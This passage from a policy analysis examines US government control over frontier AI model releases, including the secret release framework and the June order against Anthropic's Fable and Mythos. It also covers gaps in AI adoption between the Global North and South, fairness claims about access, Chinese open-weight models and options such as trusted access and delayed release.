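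In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to unofficial licensing. He writes that the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early, and when the public gets it, without authority from Congress. Some people on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as involuntary licensing in practice.

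OpenAI could legally have refused the request, an important difference from a real license. But according to Sacks, Anthropic had refused a similar request two weeks earlier and lost the ability to serve anyone. The best evidence for Conner's view is an answer Kessler gave at the July hearing. When a Democratic congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

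The White House's framework lacks even the published rules that a real license would have. The White House showed companies the finished framework in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One person who knew the text said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

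People who attended the meetings have described some of the framework's contents. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't define either term. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

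The framework excludes open-weight models. This exempts many smaller developers and researchers, but it means the closest scrutiny falls on models whose developers can still monitor users and cut off dangerous ones.

Most of these critics accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a release. Anthropic said so on the day it shut Fable down, and Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily if courts could review the decision. De Mooy proposes releasing a model automatically when the review period ends, unless officials cite a legal power to hold it and give their reasons. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants graduated remedies, so that officials who find a flaw have options besides private pressure and emergency export controls. Under rules like these, the dispute over Fable might have led to a new filter instead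 of a shutdown.

In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could get early access as a "trusted partner". The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner examined the system for Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and outsiders could not tell whether it prevented American companies from sharing their models with other governments.

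## Who loses when access is restricted, and what could be offered instead?

The order against Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days. Company policies, prices and poor internet connections restrict access for much longer. These limits affect different people, and lifting one often doesn't help someone who is still blocked by another.

### Who uses AI now

Microsoft publishes some of the most detailed estimates of AI use by country. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company estimates the share of working-age people who use AI tools in 147 economies. Microsoft starts from anonymized records of activity on its own products and adjusts them for differences in access to devices. The estimated share rises strongly with GDP.

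The table's 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and its early 2026 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The newest figures come from Nam's *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (2026). The "Global North" means the advanced economies, and the "Global South" means the rest.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points |
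|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South grew with each measurement, but the ratio barely changed. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely to use AI in early 2025 and 1.78 times as likely in mid-2026. Use is growing at nearly the same percentage rate in both groups, but the South started from a lower level.

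AI use varies far more between individual countries than these averages do. Nam gives 73.3 percent for the United Arab Emirates and 64.3 percent for Singapore. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) puts the United States in 21st place, at 33.0 percent, although it makes most of the leading models. (The article gives the Emirates 70.1 percent, Microsoft's figure for the previous quarter.) In many low-income countries the share is close to 5 percent, according to *The Next Great Divergence* from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP also estimates that nearly 70 percent of AI's 1.2 billion users live in developing countries, as do most of the world's people.

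Anthropic measures the use of Claude in each country with an index:

$$\text{usage index} = \frac{\text{share of all Claude use}}{\text{share of the world's working-age people}}$$

A country scores 1 on an index of Claude use if its share of use matches its share of the world's working-age people. Anthropic found in 2025 that the United States accounted for 21.6 percent of use, several times its share of working-age people. A separate Anthropic brief put India second in November 2025, with 5.8 percent of use, but India scores far below 1 because it has close to a fifth of the world's working-age people.

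Microsoft attributes the gap between North and South mainly to electricity, internet connections and digital skills. In the South, 65.7 percent of people are online, compared with 90.1 percent in the North. Of those online, then, about 23 percent in the South and about 31 percent in the North used AI in early 2026. On this rough calculation, if the South had the North's internet access, the gap would shrink by nearly half even if nothing else changed, and no decision by the US government or Anthropic about who may use Claude would have that effect.

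Newer models matter more to some people than to others. Microsoft cites South Korea's university entrance exam, on which GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. AI use in the country rose quickly as the models improved. If a new model arrived a year late, an English speaker might lose a little quality, but someone whose language the old model handled badly might lose most of the usefulness.

### Whom the rules keep out

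The rules themselves burden people most in countries that American companies do not serve. Microsoft estimated that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China in late 2025, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. In Israel and South Korea, where people already had products that suited them, hardly anyone used it. The exact shares are uncertain because Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

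People in countries under these restrictions have AI, but they cannot easily buy access to the best models, whatever their purpose. Many use resellers instead, some of which sell records of their customers' conversations.

Allied countries without a frontier developer can usually buy American models but have no say over whether the supply continues. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days because of the US order. Chatham House also points out that such orders shut out foreign AI safety institutes, whose tests help governments understand what the models can do. Excluding these institutes' experts also hurts a government that wants other countries to take AI risks seriously.

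The June order treated foreigners living in the United States as foreign customers too. It exempted permanent residents, but an Indian engineer can wait well over a decade for that status. More than a million international students attend American universities, and foreign researchers work in most of the large AI laboratories. A lasting rule of this kind would divide research groups whose members have all already passed their employer's checks, and it would also slow the work of the Americans in those groups.

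### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic decided who would get Claude Mythos Preview long before the government intervened. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. In early April 2026, Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The first recipients included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services and the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide* (2026), written for people who work in development finance.

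Banks outside the United States had to wait for Anthropic's Mythos model. On April 16, Anthropic's head for Britain and northern Europe said British financial institutions would get it within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Later that month, iAfrica reported that several American banks had Mythos but no bank in Australia, Britain or the rest of Europe did. The World Economic Forum's *Banks race to patch cyber vulnerabilities and other cybersecurity news* (2026) quotes Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank telling banks that lacking access was "no excuse for doing nothing". He argued that the lack of access made it more important to act quickly.

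On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them. Anthropic said it had looked for organizations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

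By November, an organization could apply for the latest version, Mythos 5.2, through a verification program for security work or one for the life sciences. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists it at the same price as Fable 5.2, so the two models no longer differ in price. On November 30, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that verified security teams at American public agencies could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for US government work.

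### A fair share of the benefits

People who object to this distribution make at least three moral claims, and the evidence supports them to different degrees. The most common is about fairness. AI can raise incomes and improve schools and health care. Countries with good connectivity, skilled workers and plenty of chips gain first, then use their gains to get further ahead. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that inequality between countries could start to grow again as a result. Anthropic has warned that richer countries' heavier use of its own product could widen global inequality, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. The argument continues that nobody earns the country of their birth, so whoever controls the technology should share it.

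Political philosophers have long disagreed about how much countries must share with one another. John Rawls held that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. He did not apply that principle between countries, which he thought owed each other only help in reaching decent institutions. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge replied that trade and shared rules tie countries together closely enough for the principle to apply between them too. Their side has an additional argument in the case of AI, because people all over the world wrote the text that the models learned from.

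The best answer to the fairness claim is that it does not establish a right to the newest model. A year-old model can help people well with a school assignment or a loan application, and a person without electricity can't use either model. A government that wanted to help the poorest would therefore pay for power lines and phone data before seeking access to Fable. Developers can also argue that they spent billions of dollars on these models and owe no one a free copy.

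This is a convincing argument against having to give access away, but it doesn't justify banning sales. A company in Nairobi that offers to pay full price for Claude isn't asking for a share of anyone's property, and its payment helps fund the next model. Only a security reason could justify turning it away. Price is also a barrier, even without a ban. In a country where the average income is $1,000 a year, a $20 monthly subscription would take almost a quarter of it.

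### An equal chance of defense

The second claim is that nobody should have to face attackers with better tools than the defender is allowed to use. This claim is stronger than the one about benefits, because a country that adopts AI slowly may still catch up, while a hospital whose systems fail during an attack may lose patients. Poor countries also tend to rely on old software and have few people to maintain it. Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven* says that a hospital or local bank has to protect every system and supplier connection, while an attacker needs only one opening. Charities face the same difficulty, and the International Civil Society Centre's *An Open Letter from Civil Society Leaders* asks others to share what they learn about threats before what it calls the "Mythos Window" closes.

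The advantage of early access can be written as:

$$h = L - d$$

*L* is the time between the first limited release and when attackers have a similar model. *d* is how long a particular defender waits for access, and *h* is that defender's head start. On November 18, according to a headline in Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026), a company head told a panel that open-source models now offered Mythos-level capabilities. If that is right, *L* was about seven and a half months. *h* was then the full seven and a half months for the first partners, five and a half months for those admitted in June, and zero for an organization that was never admitted. One executive's remark is weak evidence, but it roughly fits the lag of 4 to 7 months that Britain's AI Security Institute measured in July.

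Anthropic would reply that defenders benefit from repairs they did not make. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Malawi gets the repair with its next update. The early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Wider access to Mythos would also shorten *L*, because each new member is another place the model could leak from. iAfrica reported that Anthropic was already investigating a claim that unauthorized users had accessed Mythos in April, when the program was still small. A shorter *L* leaves every defender less time, including those who never had access.

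That reply justifies starting with the companies whose software everyone uses, many of which are American. It is weaker for software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system or a local bank's payment program, because no one at Microsoft will look for flaws there. The clinic also has to install the update, and many clinics do so late or never. Anthropic concedes much of this. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had about 200 partners at the time, at most about a thousandth of that number.

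The low cost of an attack suggests that protection has to spread quickly. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, estimates that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. That would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, and as little as $50 to $100 on cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek. The cheaper models may fail more often, so the true difference in cost is probably smaller. But attackers can endanger organizations with weak defenses without using Mythos Preview, and those organizations are the least likely to meet Anthropic's security requirements for access to it.

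### A say in the decision

The remaining claim is that people in Brazil or Nigeria should have some part in deciding how AI models are released, because they could be harmed by a cyberattack or accident those models cause. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) puts the demand in practical terms: who gets early warning, who can take part in evaluating a model, and who has time to prepare. The handling of the encryption findings in December fit the pattern it criticizes, since Washington informed Britain privately while most governments learned from a public notice.

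Political theorists call the underlying idea the all-affected principle. It seems to apply too broadly, because almost every large decision affects somebody abroad, even a central bank's decision on interest rates. Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the principle, taken seriously, would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. Where that is impractical, he thought compensating outsiders for harm could be a second-best solution.

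Another objection is that a company that finds a dangerous flaw in its model cannot consult 193 governments quickly or secretly, and some of them would rather exploit the flaw than see it fixed. Requiring every government's consent would give the least scrupulous one a veto. American voters can at least remove the officials who make such decisions now.

But foreign governments could have a say without having a vote or a veto. They could receive notice on the same day as American agencies outside the intelligence services, and their safety institutes could test models before release. A country that lost access could demand reasons and a review. These measures would not have prevented Commerce from acting on June 12, but they might have shortened what followed. The objection about American voters is also weaker than it sounds, because the framework that now governs releases is secret from them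 too.

### Free models from China

Cheap Chinese models already address part of the fairness complaint. DeepSeek publishes its weights under a license that lets anyone use and change them, and it offers a free chatbot. Microsoft estimates that Africans use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft attributes this to the lack of subscription fees and credit card requirements, and to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei and deals with telephone operators. A free model gains few users where people already like what they have, as in Israel and South Korea.

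Most of DeepSeek's African users presumably type into its chatbot and have never downloaded its weights. Their access depends on a company in Hangzhou that could start charging or withdraw the service, just as American providers could. Published weights offer more security, because another company can host the same model if DeepSeek stops. However, running them is expensive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to load, or at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Open weights therefore help a hosting company or a university directly, and an ordinary user mainly through the resulting price competition.

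If these models owe part of their quality to distillation, stopping it would also harm people who had no part in the dispute. A precedent is HIV drugs, which cost more than $10,000 per patient per year around 2000. The Indian company Cipla offered copies for $350 in 2001, and many African patients owed their treatment to manufacturers who had not paid for the original research. Supporters of patents worried, with some reason, that copying would discourage new drugs. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a copied model, unlike a copied drug, could help someone attack a bank.

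Nobody can recall the weights already in circulation, so the size of the loss depends on how stopping distillation would affect future models. Estimates of distillation's contribution suggest that stopping it would mostly delay them. The new safeguards may have delayed Z.AI's GLM-5.5 by about a month, during which a user in Lagos would have kept using GLM-5.4. The harm from repeated delays would still accumulate for people who depend on these models and cannot buy anything better.

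They would also have alternatives from elsewhere. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on December 1. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. That works out to about an eighth of the cost per completed task. But the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

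The alternatives depend on China more than they appear to. Some American open models, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling, learned partly from Chinese ones, so they would probably improve more slowly too if Chinese developers fell behind. Chinese developers may not keep their models open either, since Alibaba has kept some of its best Qwen models closed. Microsoft, which competes with these companies, says open-source AI could be a geopolitical tool that extends Chinese influence where Western services cannot easily operate.

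For third countries, how distillation is stopped matters as much as whether it is stopped. When Anthropic closes a false account, a bank in Kenya that runs a Chinese model loses at most some future improvement. Financial sanctions on the model's developer could do more harm, because the bank's cloud provider might drop the model to avoid trouble with the US government. Third countries therefore have good reason to oppose broad sanctions, at least until Ergo or something like it can replace what they would lose, but little reason to oppose better account checks.

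### What governments have asked for

India put access at the center of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first global AI summit in the series to be held in a developing country. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that favors affordable access to the basic resources of AI. Its commitments are voluntary. At the summit, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build skills, data and computing capacity.

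In Delhi, the United States argued that countries should buy what they need. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who accused Moonshot of distillation that summer, said the United States would support other countries' "AI sovereignty" while sparing them the expense of building their own infrastructure, according to Meridian International Center's *Betting on Billions of Builders*. He also rejected global governance of AI outright. The two statements are consistent because, under the American plan, a country can own its data center and choose its software but would have no vote on the rules for the models.

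China has publicly called for the opposite arrangement. In 2024 it led a UN resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and warned against letting AI become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. These proposals suit China's interests, because a country that cannot buy the best chips gains from any rule that technology should flow freely. They also contain little about how a user in Jakarta could challenge a decision by a Chinese developer or the Chinese government.

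The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing the panel's members the following February. A few days before the first Dialogue took place in July 2026, Chatham House wrote that global rules had no chance without the United States and its AI companies, and recommended using the meeting to build cooperation among regions and middle powers instead. Poorer countries can present their views at the Dialogue, but it cannot order companies to give them access.

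UNDP takes a position between the American and Chinese ones. It wants cooperation on standards, safety and open models so that AI works as "a shared public good rather than a concentrated advantage" (quoted in Daily Tribune's *UNDP*, 2026). Openness and safety conflict once a model is good enough at hacking, and UNDP's call for both leaves governments to decide how capable a model can be before it should no longer be open.

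### Courses between open and closed

The table compares six arrangements that governments and companies could choose instead of releasing everything or refusing foreigners access. "Leaks" means AI capabilities that reach people the restriction was meant to keep out.

| Arrangement | What users get | What leaks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access across borders | The best model, for approved organizations | Answers resold or stolen from approved accounts | The developer, unless Washington objects |
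| Delayed release | The full model, weeks or months later | Little before release | The developer or the US government |
| Open weights for older models | A good model that nobody can take away | The whole model, permanently | The developer, once |
| US export packages | American chips, data centers and models together | Some chips and computing time | Washington and the companies |
| Shared computing or benefits | Cheaper computing, training or money | Depends on what members run | The members or the UN |
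| National AI programs | Services in local languages and under local law | Little, unless the country builds a frontier model | Each government |

Trusted access is the best response to the claim about defense, because it gives the tool to the people who repair systems. It would be fairer if Anthropic chose members by the importance of their systems and the quality of their security, regardless of nationality. Developers could also admit organizations that defend many smaller ones, such as a national response center for cyberattacks, because a rural hospital is unlikely to pass a demanding security review by itself. The weakness is that the US government makes the final decision, as it did in June when the Commerce Department chose the "trusted partners" described in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

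A delay is easier to accept if everyone outside the testing group waits together, as they did during OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, which lasted about two weeks. A longer wait for foreigners alone would use up their head start over attackers, while distillers could still get access through false accounts. Delaying particular skills would make more sense. Most customers lose nothing if a model refuses to write exploits for its first six months, provided that approved defenders abroad can get those skills on the same day as American defenders.

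Publishing the weights of older models would help poor and barred users more than any other item in the table, because nobody could switch the models off. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 after it had newer models to sell, and OpenAI released separate open-weight models in 2025. Publishing a model adds little danger if free models elsewhere are already as capable, so one reasonable rule would be to publish it once the best open-weight rivals have matched it on dangerous skills. If those rivals are several months behind, companies could be releasing models less than a year old.

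Two drawbacks will limit how often developers release the weights of older models. An older model still earns money, and Chinese developers could distill it more effectively with its weights than from its text alone. But a company that can download last year's Claude has less reason to create 25,000 false accounts to question it, though demand for answers from the newest model would remain.

The Trump administration prefers export packages. A July 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to promote complete sets of American AI technology, from chips to applications, to approved foreign buyers. OpenAI has a similar program, and Chatham House mentions data centers in the Emirates and Norway. Its *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) sees some merit in such deals for middle powers, which could offer data, energy or preferential treatment in return. It says the next great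 advance in cyber capability is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China.

A data center on the buyer's own soil does not protect it from an order like the one in June. A package would be worth more if it came with a promise to keep serving hospitals, banks and other essential users, and to give notice before any cutoff. Washington might resist making that promise, because the power to cut off a misbehaving customer is one reason it is willing to export at all. Without it, though, a cautious buyer will keep a Chinese model in reserve.

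Shared computing or money would reach people who have nothing to trade, but the amounts under discussion are modest. Guterres's $3 billion fund would provide $3 each for a billion people. That would buy each person 75,000 tokens of output from Claude Fable 5.2, or about 14 long worked solutions, and ten times as much from a model at a tenth of the price. A fund of this size would therefore do more by paying for connections, teaching and cheap open models than by buying access to frontier models. A shared computing center could also train models for languages that companies neglect, but its members would have to agree on who may use it and for what. A center large enough to train a frontier model would raise the same security questions as a private one.

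National programs have the best record so far, mostly when they have aimed to use AI rather than build the strongest model. The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and now lead Microsoft's ranking. South Korea created a national AI committee, brought AI into schools and public services, and raised use by 15 percentage points in a year, to 40.6 percent. Much of that growth came through ChatGPT, and Korea had become its second-largest market by paying subscribers. In Euronews' *How Microsoft believes AI sovereignty can bridge the global divide* (2026), a Microsoft executive said that AI sovereignty "doesn't mean doing it alone". Microsoft has an interest in saying so because it sells cloud services to such governments, but Korea's experience supports the claim.

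Korea's approach does not protect against the supplier stopping access. A government can get some protection cheaply by keeping an open-weight model ready on computers it controls and regularly testing whether its hospitals and tax offices can switch to it. After a cutoff, they would still have a model, though a worse one than before.
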